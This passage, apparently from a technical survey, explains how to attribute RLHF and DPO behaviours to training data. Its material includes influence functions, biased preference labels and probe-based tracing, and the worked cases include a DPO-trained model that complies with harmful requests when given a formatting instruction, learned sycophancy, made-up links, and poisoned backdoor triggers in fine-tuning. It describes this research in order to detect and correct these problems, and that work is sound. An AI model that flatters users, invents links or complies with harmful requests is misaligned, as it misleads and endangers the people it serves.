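The methods described so far attribute a policy change to records, answers or prompts, and take the rewards as given. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rewards come from a reward model trained on human judgements. If a chatbot starts to flatter its users, a developer may find the flattering answers that training reinforced and still not know whose judgements led the reward model to score them highly.

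### From a label to a policy

In RLHF, a human label affects the policy only through the reward model's scores. Developers also penalise the policy for drifting too far from its starting model, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

Let $w_i$ be the weight of preference pair $i$ in training, $\phi$ the reward model's parameters, $\theta$ the policy's parameters and $f$ the attribution target. The chain rule gives the label's effect on the target:

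$$\frac{df}{dw_i} = \nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\;\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial \phi}\;\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial w_i}.$$

The last factor in the product is the label's effect on the reward model, and the middle factor is the reward model's effect on the policy. A method that estimates only one of these effects leaves the product unknown. For example, Liu and colleagues and Shu and colleagues take the scores of rollouts as given and estimate how the rollouts moved the policy, so their results don't identify which labels influenced a score.

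Knowing how a label changed the reward model isn't enough either. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use a standard formula for the policy that best balances the reward $r$ against the penalty:

$$\pi_*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose every answer is either plain or flattering, and a group of labels raises the score of flattering answers by 1 point. Without those labels the two kinds score the same, and training leaves their shares unchanged.

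| Flattering answers before training | Penalty strength $\beta$ | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 45% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 99.96% |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 | 7 in a million |

The labels have the same effect on the reward model in every row. If they had raised the scores of plain and flattering answers equally, the reward model would have changed but the policy would not, because scores affect the policy only through their differences between answers to the same prompt.

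DPO removes the middle step. Rearranging the formula expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + c(x).$$

The term $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. DPO replaces the reward model with this expression and fits the policy's parameters directly to the labels. The effect of a label is then $\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\,\partial\theta/\partial w_i$, which requires one estimate instead of two.

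### Influence functions

Influence functions are the usual tool for estimating a label's effect on a reward model. They estimate how a trained model would change if one training example had been given slightly more or less weight.

Suppose training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss $L$. If we give example $i$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, the minimum moves, but the gradient there must still be zero:

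$$\nabla L(\phi) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_i(\phi) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$\frac{d\phi}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(\phi),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss. The gradient is the example's push, and the inverse Hessian converts it into the distance the minimum moves. The same push moves the minimum further in a direction where the loss is nearly flat than in one where it curves steeply. TracIn's dot product leaves this correction out.

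The simplest case is a model that fits one number to ten ratings by minimising half the squared error. The best fit is their mean, and the curvature is 1. If the mean is 5 and one rating is 14, that rating's gradient is −9 and its influence is +9. Removing the rating means setting $\varepsilon$ to −1/10, so the mean is estimated to fall by 0.9. It actually falls by 1, from 5 to 4. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it, and neither is generally true of a neural network.

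Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply this to preference pairs. The reward model's loss on a pair with accepted answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$ is

$$\ell_i(\phi) = -\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The target is the loss on a small validation set of trusted pairs, so the score of a training pair is

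$$I(i) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\phi)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(\phi).$$

A positive score means that giving the pair more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted pairs.

The reward model was a version of Llama-3-8B with 42 million trainable parameters, so the Hessian would have nearly two quadrillion entries. Min and colleagues avoid it with an existing approximation called DataInf. It treats the Hessian as an average of simple matrices, one for each training pair, and each of these has an inverse that a short formula gives exactly:

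$$\big(vv^{\top} + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{\lambda + v^{\top}v}\right).$$

Here $v$ is the pair's gradient and $\lambda$ is a small constant. DataInf then averages the inverses, whereas the exact calculation would average the matrices first and then invert the result. DataInf's approximation leaves only dot products between gradients to compute.

Min and colleagues compress each gradient from 160 MB to 256 KB. They shuffle its entries, give each a random sign, divide them into 65,536 bins and add up each bin, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. For 100,000 pairs, compression took 11.1 hours and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours.

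### Finding biased labels

To test the scores, Min and colleagues corrupted some labels in a public Anthropic dataset, in which people had judged which of two chatbot answers was more helpful. They simulated labellers who favour long answers by marking the longer answer as accepted in a random fifth of the pairs, which changed 6.56% of all labels. To simulate labellers who favour sycophancy, they had two language models rate how much each answer flattered or agreed with the user, then swapped the labels where the accepted answer was slightly less sycophantic than the rejected one. This changed 4.17% of the labels. Each training set had 15,000 pairs. The validation sets contained pairs in which people had accepted the shorter or the less sycophantic answer.

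| Measure | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, AUC | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Best of four simpler detectors, AUC | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Influence functions, average precision | 0.237 | 0.121 |

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen corrupted pair ranks above a randomly chosen uncorrupted one, so guessing would give 0.5. The simpler detectors used the reward model's confidence or the distance between a pair's activations and those of the validation pairs. Influence functions also found more corrupted labels than GPT-4o did at the same false alarm rate.

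The low average precision matters more to someone who has to check the labels by hand. To catch 80% of the corrupted length labels, a reviewer would have to read about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, and only one in seven of those would be corrupted. To catch the same share of corrupted sycophancy labels, the reviewer would have to read about 7,800 pairs, and only one in 16 would be corrupted.

Some of the apparent false alarms may have been labelling errors in the original data. In the uncorrupted dataset, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 pairs with the most harmful length scores to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

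Min and colleagues also swapped the labels of the worst-scoring pairs and retrained. Swapping 9.84% of the labels raised accuracy on pairs with a short accepted answer from 50% to 64%, above the 59% of a reward model trained on uncorrupted labels. But accuracy on pairs with a long accepted answer fell from 45% to 38%, so part of the gain was a new bias towards short answers. The figures imply that the reward model trained on uncorrupted labels ranked only 49% of all the validation pairs correctly, no better than guessing, so we may learn little from the length experiment about a reward model that works.

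The validation set determines what counts as harmful. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With pairs from a different dataset, the AUC for length bias fell to 0.620. An investigator therefore has to suspect a particular bias and have suitable examples of it before the scores are useful.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) had less success pruning data for a smaller reward model that compared summaries without seeing the original text (*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*). Removing the 10% of pairs with the worst influence scores raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. A plain dot product of gradients was better at finding the most helpful pairs. Removing the top 30% by that measure reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence left it at about 56%. The inverse Hessian,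 which the dot product omits, seems to be worth computing mainly for finding bad labels.

### Correcting a labeller

Influence scores could also show labellers where their judgement differs from an expert's. Min and colleagues simulated this with two labellers, Alice and Bob. Real people had scored each answer for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and each simulated labeller chose the answer in a pair with the higher weighted sum of these scores. Alice, the expert, gave verbosity a negative weight, while Bob gave it a positive one. They agreed on about 73% of pairs.

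Bob labelled the 8,218 pairs used to train the reward model, and Alice labelled the 432 pairs in the validation set. Min and colleagues calculated how much each of Bob's labels influenced the loss on Alice's pairs, then split his labels at the median into a helpful half and a harmful half. They fitted a linear classifier to separate the halves using the four scores, and used its weights as Bob's new weights. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%. It fell when they used two of the simpler detectors instead of influence functions.

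The reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%, so a large improvement in the labels had a small effect even on the model trained directly on them. The setup also favours the method, because Alice and Bob agree on how correct or verbose each answer is and differ only in how much weight they give each quality. A real labeller may misjudge correctness, and wouldn't adjust by fitting a classifier to thousands of scores. Min and colleagues trained no policy in these experiments, so they measured only the effect of labels on reward models.

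### What the labels have in common

Someone reading a ranked list of pairs still has to work out what the pairs have in common. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start with the patterns instead. They convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each list with a few active features, then learns the recurring differences. They use 32 features for each dataset, with about four active in a typical pair. A language model reads examples of each feature and describes it in words, and a second model checks the description against new pairs.

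The features show which preferences a dataset could measure. If both answers to every prompt are equally formal, labellers cannot express a preference about formality. To find the preferences people did express, Movva and colleagues used a regression that predicts the accepted answer from the features and controls for length. Across seven datasets, predictions from the features improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a reward model's predictions did.

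Preferences often differed between datasets. On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. In the Anthropic dataset that Min and colleagues used, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered that chance by 14 points, so a developer who mixes the two datasets is training on opposing signals.

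Some patterns in labellers' choices could also mislead a reward model. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning sustainability made an answer 34 percentage points less likely to be chosen, although three-quarters of the labellers placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, but a reward model could learn to penalise mentions of it even where it is relevant.

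These correlations don't prove that a feature caused anyone's choice, but a reward model can learn them either way. Movva and colleagues tested this for refusals on LMArena by swapping the labels of up to 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and retraining a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores did not change significantly. This is good evidence that a recognisable kind of judgement changed the reward model, but again it doesn't show that the policy changed.

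### Scoring pairs for DPO

With DPO, the same kind of experiment can test the policy itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, derive the influence score for a DPO pair, leaving out the inverse Hessian:

$$\text{score} = \beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\;\big\langle v_{\text{val}},\; g^+ - g^-\big\rangle.$$

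Here $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the accepted and rejected answers, and $v_{\text{val}}$ is a weighted average of the same difference over the validation pairs. The margin $\Delta$ measures how far training has already moved the model towards the accepted answer, so a pair the model has learned well has a score near zero. A high score means the pair is helpful, which is the reverse of Min and colleagues' convention.

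Zhang and colleagues divided 5,000 pairs into thirds by score and continued training on each third. The lowest third made the model worse on new pairs, as expected, and the middle third worked best. Training on the highest third helped at first, but the loss on new pairs then rose, which suggests that the highest scores partly reflect quirks of the validation set. They also found that the same pair can help one model and harm another.

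Scoring those 5,000 pairs for a model with a billion parameters took about 10 hours on one GPU. Some preference datasets are more than fifty times as large.

### Harmful requests with a formatting instruction

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared activations instead of using gradients. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it reads a text, and comparing them takes much less computation. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, which had released copies from just before and after DPO.

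Both copies refused certain harmful requests, but the copy from after DPO often complied when the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. It complied with one such request in 95% of its answers, while the earlier copy always refused. The effect was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version. Nobody had planted this behaviour, and Xiao and Aranguri first noticed it while using requests from a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

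The DPO data contained 378,000 pairs of answers. For each prompt, several language models from a pool of 20 wrote answers, and GPT-4o, rather than a person, graded them. The best answer became the accepted one, and another, chosen at random, became the rejected one. The tracing method would work the same way on human labels.

Let $h(x,y)$ be the activations of the model from *before* DPO at one layer as it reads prompt $x$ and answer $y$, averaged over the words. The method compares two vectors:

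$$b = h(x, y_{\text{after}}) - h(x, y_{\text{before}}), \qquad d_i = h(x_i, y_i^+) - h(x_i, y_i^-).$$

Xiao and Aranguri calculated the behaviour vector $b$ as the difference between the model's answers to the same prompt after and before DPO, averaged over 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour. The pair vector $d_i$ is the difference between the accepted and rejected answers in training pair $i$. Each pair's score is the cosine similarity of $b$ and $d_i$, which is negative if the vectors point in opposing directions.

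Suppose activations had only two components, compliance and length, and the behaviour vector were (4, 1). Each pair's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the behaviour vector. A pair whose accepted answer complies and is slightly longer, with vector (2, 1), would score 0.98. A pair whose accepted answer is only longer, with vector (0, 3), would score 0.24. A pair whose accepted answer refuses, with vector (−2, 0), would score −0.97.

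The method is closer to Zhang and colleagues' formula than it looks. If the log-probability of an answer were a linear function of its activations plus a term that depends only on the prompt, $g^+ - g^-$ would equal $d_i$, and the cosine would be the influence score without its weights and magnitudes. Real networks are not linear in this way, so the ranking needs checking. *Concept Influence* reports that similar shortcuts matched or beat standard influence functions and ran more than 20 times faster, but became less accurate when the data differed too much.

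Xiao and Aranguri first checked the behaviour vector by adding it to the activations of the pre-DPO model. The model then complied with harmful requests, but only if they included a formatting instruction. The highest-ranked training pairs also matched this behaviour. They were mostly explicit or harmful requests with detailed instructions on tone or format, and the accepted answer complied while the rejected one refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer refused.

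### What retraining showed

The strongest evidence comes from changing the data and rerunning DPO on the earlier copy of the model. Xiao and Aranguri measured the share of harmful answers to 120 requests from real conversations.

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
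| Swapped the labels of those pairs | 78% | The same, and slightly worse at maths |
| Removed every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change in maths |

Removing or swapping the same number of pairs had less effect when they were chosen using a gradient method or GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings. The 30,000 pairs, as a group, therefore caused much of the behaviour, but they make up 8% of the dataset, and the experiment does not show which of them mattered.

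The ranking may not be the best way to find a few responsible judgements. When Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, the smallest number they tried, both rival methods, gradients and a language model as judge, reduced the behaviour more. For other behaviours, filtering can fail altogether.

The 84% result is less precise than it appears. Each ranking method picked a different set of four source models, and the best set came from a variant that compared pairs with each of the 150 behaviour vectors separately. Dropping a source model also removes far more data. If the 20 models had contributed equally, removing four would have deleted about 37% of the pairs, most of which were unrelated to harmful requests.

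Ranking the full dataset cost about $30 in computing time with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with GPT-5-mini. These figures exclude the cost of the behaviour vector. To find 150 suitable prompts for it, Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000. For each prompt, they generated 100 answers from each of the two copies of the model with a formatting instruction and 100 without, then had GPT-5-mini rate all 3.2 million answers. At the ranking's price per answer, the ratings alone would cost roughly $2,100. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, but ranking by toxicity needs none of them. The activation method is therefore cheap mainly for someone who already has clear examples of the behaviour.

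For cases without such examples, Xiao and Aranguri tried comparing random conversations with random training pairs and grouping the ones that matched. In one group, the model complied more often with harmful requests, but they don't claim that this group would have revealed the role of the formatting instruction.

### Predicting what DPO will change

Bhalla and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tried to find such behaviours before training. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs behind Ai2's later Olmo 3 models. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the model's activations as it read the answers, then grouped features that tended to occur together. For each group, they measured how much more often it was active in accepted answers than in rejected ones, and used that difference to predict how DPO would change the group's activity.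 To test the predictions, they had the model answer Dolci prompts before and after DPO and measured how much each group's activity changed.

The predicted and observed changes had an $R^2$ of 0.9, so the prediction accounted for 90% of the variation between groups. Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, describes this as predicting "which behaviors DPO will amplify or suppress". However, the figure covers only the activity of feature groups on prompts from the training data. It doesn't measure how often users would see a given behaviour or how much any one pair contributed. A high value is also less surprising than it sounds, because DPO directly trains a model to favour what accepted answers have and rejected ones lack.

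Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, with an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, but examining them revealed changes that an ordinary evaluation would miss. Scores on standard sycophancy tests barely changed after DPO, yet the model had begun to praise users who sent it nonsensical physics theories. It also added more web links to answers on sensitive topics, and almost all the links it produced were made up. One cluster of preference pairs rewarded fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

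The method also found pairs that rewarded complying with harmful requests, often framed as fiction, and DPO on Dolci made the model refuse fewer such requests. Ai2 (2026) notes that Goodfire could trace this regression because the individual pairs, intermediate models and training recipes are public. Few outside investigators have such records for a commercial chatbot.

As a further check, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote 5% of the training data to make the model mention goblins, and it then did so in about half its answers on a set of benchmarks. Several changes to training suppressed these mentions. The researchers built their goblin detector from separate examples of the planted trait, so the experiment tests whether they could remove a behaviour they already knew about, not whether they could have discovered it.

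One of those changes, reward shaping, follows from the formula for the best policy. If $s(x,y)$ measures how strongly an answer shows an unwanted feature, training on $r(x,y) - \lambda s(x,y)$ removes some of the incentive to produce it. Reward shaping was the most reliable way to restore refusals of harmful requests in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Behaviours tied to particular prompts were harder to fix. Of the four that Bhalla and colleagues targeted, only the made-up links fell by a statistically significant amount. The fan fiction persisted even after they filtered out the matching pairs, and they found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the supervised fine-tuning data used before DPO.

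## How accurate is attribution when the true cause is known?

Checking whether an attribution method's ranking is correct requires independent evidence of the cause, because the method always produces a ranking and the top results usually look plausible. Suppose a chatbot has begun to flatter its users, and the ten highest-scoring rollouts are all flattering answers. Training on those rollouts may have caused the flattery. But a policy that already flatters users also writes flattering answers, so a method that only finds text resembling the behaviour would produce the same list.

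Retraining without the top-ranked data can provide that evidence, but the results are noisy. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured the noise in three supervised tasks. They divided the variance that comes from the random seed by the variance that comes from the choice of training data. This ratio, $\lambda$, was 0.19 and 0.39 for two language models and 3.43 for an image classifier. With $R$ retraining runs per subset of the data, noise multiplies the measured correlation by

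$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

For the image classifier, noise between runs would limit even a perfect method to a score of 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. RL-IF's scores of about 0.2 are based on 32 runs per group, so the same level of noise would lower them by only 5%. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it, which matches the accuracy of the usual five-run test with two to five times fewer runs.

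Researchers can test an attribution method against a known cause by inserting a training signal meant to produce an unusual behaviour, then checking whether the method traces the behaviour to that signal. They also have to confirm that the signal caused the behaviour. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) therefore distinguishes between the known origin of training data, the credit a method gives it, and the measured effect of removing it.

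### Planted causes in supervised training

Early tests of this kind came from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into a training set. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) mixed 150 images of handwritten zeros into 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, and gave the zeros the same label as the aeroplanes. When the classifier labelled new zeros, standard influence methods consistently failed to rank the training zeros as influential.

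The problem was the size of the gradients. Once a model predicts an example confidently, the example's gradient is small, so its influence score is small too, even if the model learned about zeros only from such examples. Dividing each gradient by its length, which leaves only its direction, improved average precision by up to 25 times. The best of the corrected methods, GAS, scores examples by cosine similarity instead of a dot product and often found every planted example with no false positives.

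Attribution can also succeed with a language model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions and poisoned about a tenth of the examples to teach the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a certain context. Other examples paired the same trigger with the right answer in different contexts. The trained model gave the planted answer to 81% of the prompts that should have triggered it. When TracIn ranked the training examples by their influence on the planted answer, 95% of its top 5% were poisoned, compared with about 10% for a ranking by gradient size. Retraining without TracIn's top 10% cut the rate of planted answers to 5%, as low as retraining without any of the poisoned examples.

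This success depended on the attribution method and the target. With the model's explanation as the target, only 12% of TracIn's top examples were poisoned. Three other gradient methods reached only 26% to 32% even with the right target. When the question used to compute the target lacked the trigger, TracIn's average precision fell from 0.87 to 0.31. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) reports that influence methods performed poorly at finding planted examples in an image task where 1% of the training images carried a small added pattern.

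### A planted word in reinforcement learning

Nautiyal applied the planted-cause method to reinforcement learning in BehaviorTrace, an open set of tests. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes gives, so training began with a 200-step supervised warm-up on ten examples of the right response.

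The model was then trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps, each with four prompts and four answers per prompt. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the answers were eligible for a bonus of 8 points if they contained QZXBT. The answers that received the bonus are the planted cause. They made up about 9% of all answers and nearly half of those from the first 200 steps. Since only half the answers were eligible, the model must already have been writing QZXBT in about 90% of its answers during those steps.

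To check whether the boosted answers mattered, Nautiyal retrained the model without them. The share of test prompts on which it produced QZXBT fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs, while removing the same number of random other answers changed nothing. This is good evidence that the bonus had an effect, but it comes from an earlier, closely matched setup in which the bonus continued throughout training. There were only 20 test prompts, so the smallest drop was three answers. In one run, the model still produced QZXBT on about 65% of the prompts after retraining without the boosted answers, so the bonus accounted for only part of the behaviour.

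### The right steps, but not the right answers

The first test used one gradient per training step and gave all 16 answers in a step the same score. Precision is the share of the k top-ranked answers that were boosted, where k is the total number of boosted answers. The table gives the results for three runs that differed only in their random seed.

| Ranking | Precision, whole run | Precision, first 200 steps only |
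|---|---|---|
| GAS | 0.404, 0.383, 0.421 | 0.473, 0.451, 0.460 |
| Simplified TRAK, another gradient method | 0.399, 0.384, 0.415 | 0.482, 0.458, 0.441 |
| TracIn at saved checkpoints | 0.402, 0.392, 0.413 | 0.472, 0.452, 0.452 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422, 0.396, 0.385 | 0.466, 0.465, 0.450 |
| Chance | 0.094, 0.094, 0.086 | 0.472, 0.468, 0.432 |
| Best possible ranking of steps | 0.582, 0.572, 0.551 | 0.582, 0.572, 0.551 |

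Over the whole run, every method scored more than four times as high as chance, but so did gradient size, which uses no target and therefore contains no information about QZXBT. Within the first 200 steps, no method was usefully better than chance. Picking answers at random from the period when the bonus applied would have scored higher over the whole run than any of the methods.

The low scores within the first 200 steps are partly due to the test. Boosted and ordinary answers in the same step share a gradient, so even the best possible ranking of steps would have scored only about 0.11 above chance. A baseline modelled on Hu and colleagues' one-round method scored zero over the whole run because it used only recent rollouts, and the cause lay much earlier.

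### Why gradient size looked like attribution

GRPO divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what this does when each answer is simply right or wrong. A group of $G$ answers with $k$ right ones contributes

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big),$$

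where $\bar s_+$ is the average gradient of the log-probability of the right answers and $\bar s_-$ is the same average for the wrong ones. With four answers, the factor in front is 0.43 if one or three are right, 0.5 if two are, and zero if they all have the same reward.

If one answer in four earns a bonus and the rewards are otherwise equal, the advantages are the same whether the bonus is 8 points or 0.01. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) generalises this, showing that the squared advantages have the same sum in every group where the rewards differ, even slightly.

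A step's gradient therefore tends to be large when many of its groups have mixed rewards. The random bonus created such groups. If all four answers contain QZXBT and are otherwise equally good, random eligibility still gives them different rewards in seven groups out of eight. The steps where the bonus applied had large gradients as a result, and a bonus for any other common word would have had the same effect. GAS uses only the gradient's direction, but this does not solve the problem, because a step without mixed groups has a gradient of zero and no direction to compare.

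The bonus also sometimes discouraged the planted behaviour. When every answer in a group contained QZXBT, and so showed the behaviour, GRPO made the boosted answers more likely but the others less likely. A method that looks for text resembling the behaviour cannot tell the boosted answers from the others.

### Fluency and unstable verdicts

Nautiyal next computed a separate gradient for each answer. The training logs held only hashes, short codes that identify a text but can't be turned back into it, so this test used new answers from the model saved at step 100. The task was also easier, because the method had to rank two answers to the same prompt, placing the one containing QZXBT above the one without it. Guessing would be right half the time, and searching the text for QZXBT would always be right.

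Fluency, the average log-probability the model assigns to the tokens of an answer, did at least as well as any gradient method. In the third run, fluency and gradient size each picked the right answer 72% of the time, and GAS picked it 67% of the time. By step 100, between 82% and 93% of the answers contained QZXBT, so an answer without it had a low probability. Any score that rises with probability will separate answers with the planted word from answers without it, even if the score has nothing to do with that word.

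Nautiyal controlled for fluency by subtracting the part of each score that could be predicted from it. The new target was the gradient of a sentence containing QZXBT minus the gradient of the same sentence with a neutral word in its place.

| Share of pairs ranked correctly, after the control | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction (GAS) | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

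Direction did better than chance in two runs, and size did so in two others. No run met the standard set in advance, which required direction to clearly beat both chance and size. With new answers from the second run's model, the result for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance.

That reversal is less striking than it sounds, because the first figure had a margin of error of about 0.08, so two samples from the same model could plausibly differ by 0.1. Sampling error is a less likely explanation for the gap of about 0.2 in gradient size between the second run and the others. The three models, trained identically apart from the seed, also produced QZXBT at different rates, for 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. A result from one run and one sample of answers is therefore weak evidence.

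Nautiyal compared the gradient for the QZXBT tokens alone with a target built from QZXBT as it occurred in the model's real answers. The cosine similarity was positive in all three runs (0.23, 0.11 and 0.30). With a target that put QZXBT artificially at the start of a reply, it was −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. Both targets contain the same word, so the match depends on context as well as spelling. The other words obscure this signal in the gradient of a whole answer, so scoring short passages instead of whole rollouts might work better. However, no test has yet shown that this finds the training examples responsible, and a behaviour such as flattery may be spread over an entire answer.

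### Six checks for an attribution test

Nautiyal recommends that anyone testing attribution in reinforcement learning should:

- compare the method with a ranking by gradient size alone, which the method has to beat;
- work out how far the best possible score is above chance before setting a pass mark;
- verify that the recorded gradients cover the parameters and tokens involved in the behaviour;
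- build the target from the behaviour as it occurs in the model's real answers;
- compare the method with fluency, and control for fluency in the results;
- repeat the test with several training runs and several fresh samples of answers.

A bug prompted the check on recorded gradients. An early version of BehaviorTrace kept gradients for only the first 65,536 parameters, which covered the entries for about 43 tokens in the model's vocabulary. QZXBT was not among them, so no method could have found it. The corrected version compresses the whole gradient. Nautiyal also discarded one run that had silently resumed from an earlier attempt and mixed the records of the two.

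BehaviorTrace has a single author and tests one small model, one planted word and one training algorithm. Its tests on single answers cover only one checkpoint per run and one of the three gradient methods. The planted cause was also unusual, because many answers that got the bonus must have been almost identical to answers that didn't. The results are therefore weak evidence that attribution fails in reinforcement learning generally, but much better evidence that a method can score several times above chance without finding the cause. This affects how far we can trust any published result that lacks these controls.

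### Where the calculation goes wrong

Testing a method on a planted cause can show that it failed, but not which part of the calculation was at fault. Deng and colleagues looked for the sources of error in supervised training, for methods that follow an example's effect through later steps. As in their Llama experiment, they compared the estimates with the effect of removing an example from one step while keeping the later batches as recorded. The errors came mainly from a formula that did not match the real training procedure and from the assumption that small changes have linear effects. Rounding and other hardware effects contributed little.

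The most important mismatch was the optimiser. AdamW moves the parameters by roughly

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon},$$

where $m_t$ is a running average of past gradients, $v_t$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. (This leaves out weight decay and a correction for the first few steps.) Removing an example changes both averages, and they carry the change into later steps. A formula for SGD follows only the parameters. The corrected method, AdamW-influence, follows the parameters and both averages, which takes about three times as much computation and working memory.

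| Model trained with AdamW | Learning rate | Rank correlation, SGD formula | Rank correlation, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Simple digit classifier | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional digit classifier | 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |

The formula has to match the optimiser, so the AdamW formula is not always better. When Deng and colleagues trained the simple classifier with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the SGD formula had a correlation of 0.71 and the AdamW formula had 0.05.

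Even with the right formula, the linear approximation becomes less accurate as training steps get larger and more numerous. For the simple classifier, the correlation fell from 0.95 at a learning rate of 0.000001 to 0.04 at 0.01. Training GPT-2 on twice as much data, which took 96 steps instead of 48, lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33 at the highest learning rate tested but barely changed it at a tenth of that rate. Estimates for examples used near the end of training were almost perfect at every learning rate tested, because errors had few later steps in which to build up.

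Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error of each score without retraining. The estimated error grows with the learning rate and with roughly the square of the shift that removing the example causes. On two small image classifiers, the estimated error had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error. An investigator could use these estimates to set aside the least reliable scores.

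Another remedy is to follow each example for only a few training steps. When the scores were used to select training data for the simple classifier, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001. Short horizons suit data selection better than investigation, because the cause being investigated may have come much earlier. In BehaviorTrace, the last boosted answer came about 800 steps before the end of training.

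Deng and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, where removing an example would also change the later batches that they held fixed.

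## What if no small set of examples is responsible?

Ranking training examples by influence assumes that a few of them matter much more than the rest and that their effects roughly add up. But the cause may be spread across many examples, so that removing any small part of the data changes little, or one example's effect may depend on which others are present.

Two training examples, A and B, are enough to show the problem. The table gives the rate of a behaviour after training on each combination of the two.

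| Training data | Rate if either example is enough | Rate if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| A only | 60% | 0% |
| B only | 60% | 0% |
| A and B | 60% | 60% |

If either of two examples, A and B, is enough to cause the behaviour, removing just one changes nothing. Both then have a leave-one-out effect of zero, although together they cause all of the behaviour. If both are needed, removing either one eliminates the full 60-point effect, so their individual effects sum to 120. Removing them one at a time does identify both, but someone who tests A without B will conclude that A is harmless.

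The interaction measures how far the effects are from adding up:

$$f(A,B) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\varnothing),$$

where $f$ is the rate after training on the examples in brackets. It is −60 points if either example is enough and +60 if both are needed. Measuring it takes four training runs. Testing every combination of ten examples would take 1,024.

Reinforcement learning can make one example's effect depend on others by design. GRPO scores each answer relative to the rest of its group, so deleting the only correct answer also removes the wrong answers' effect on the policy update.

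### Bad advice as a concentrated cause

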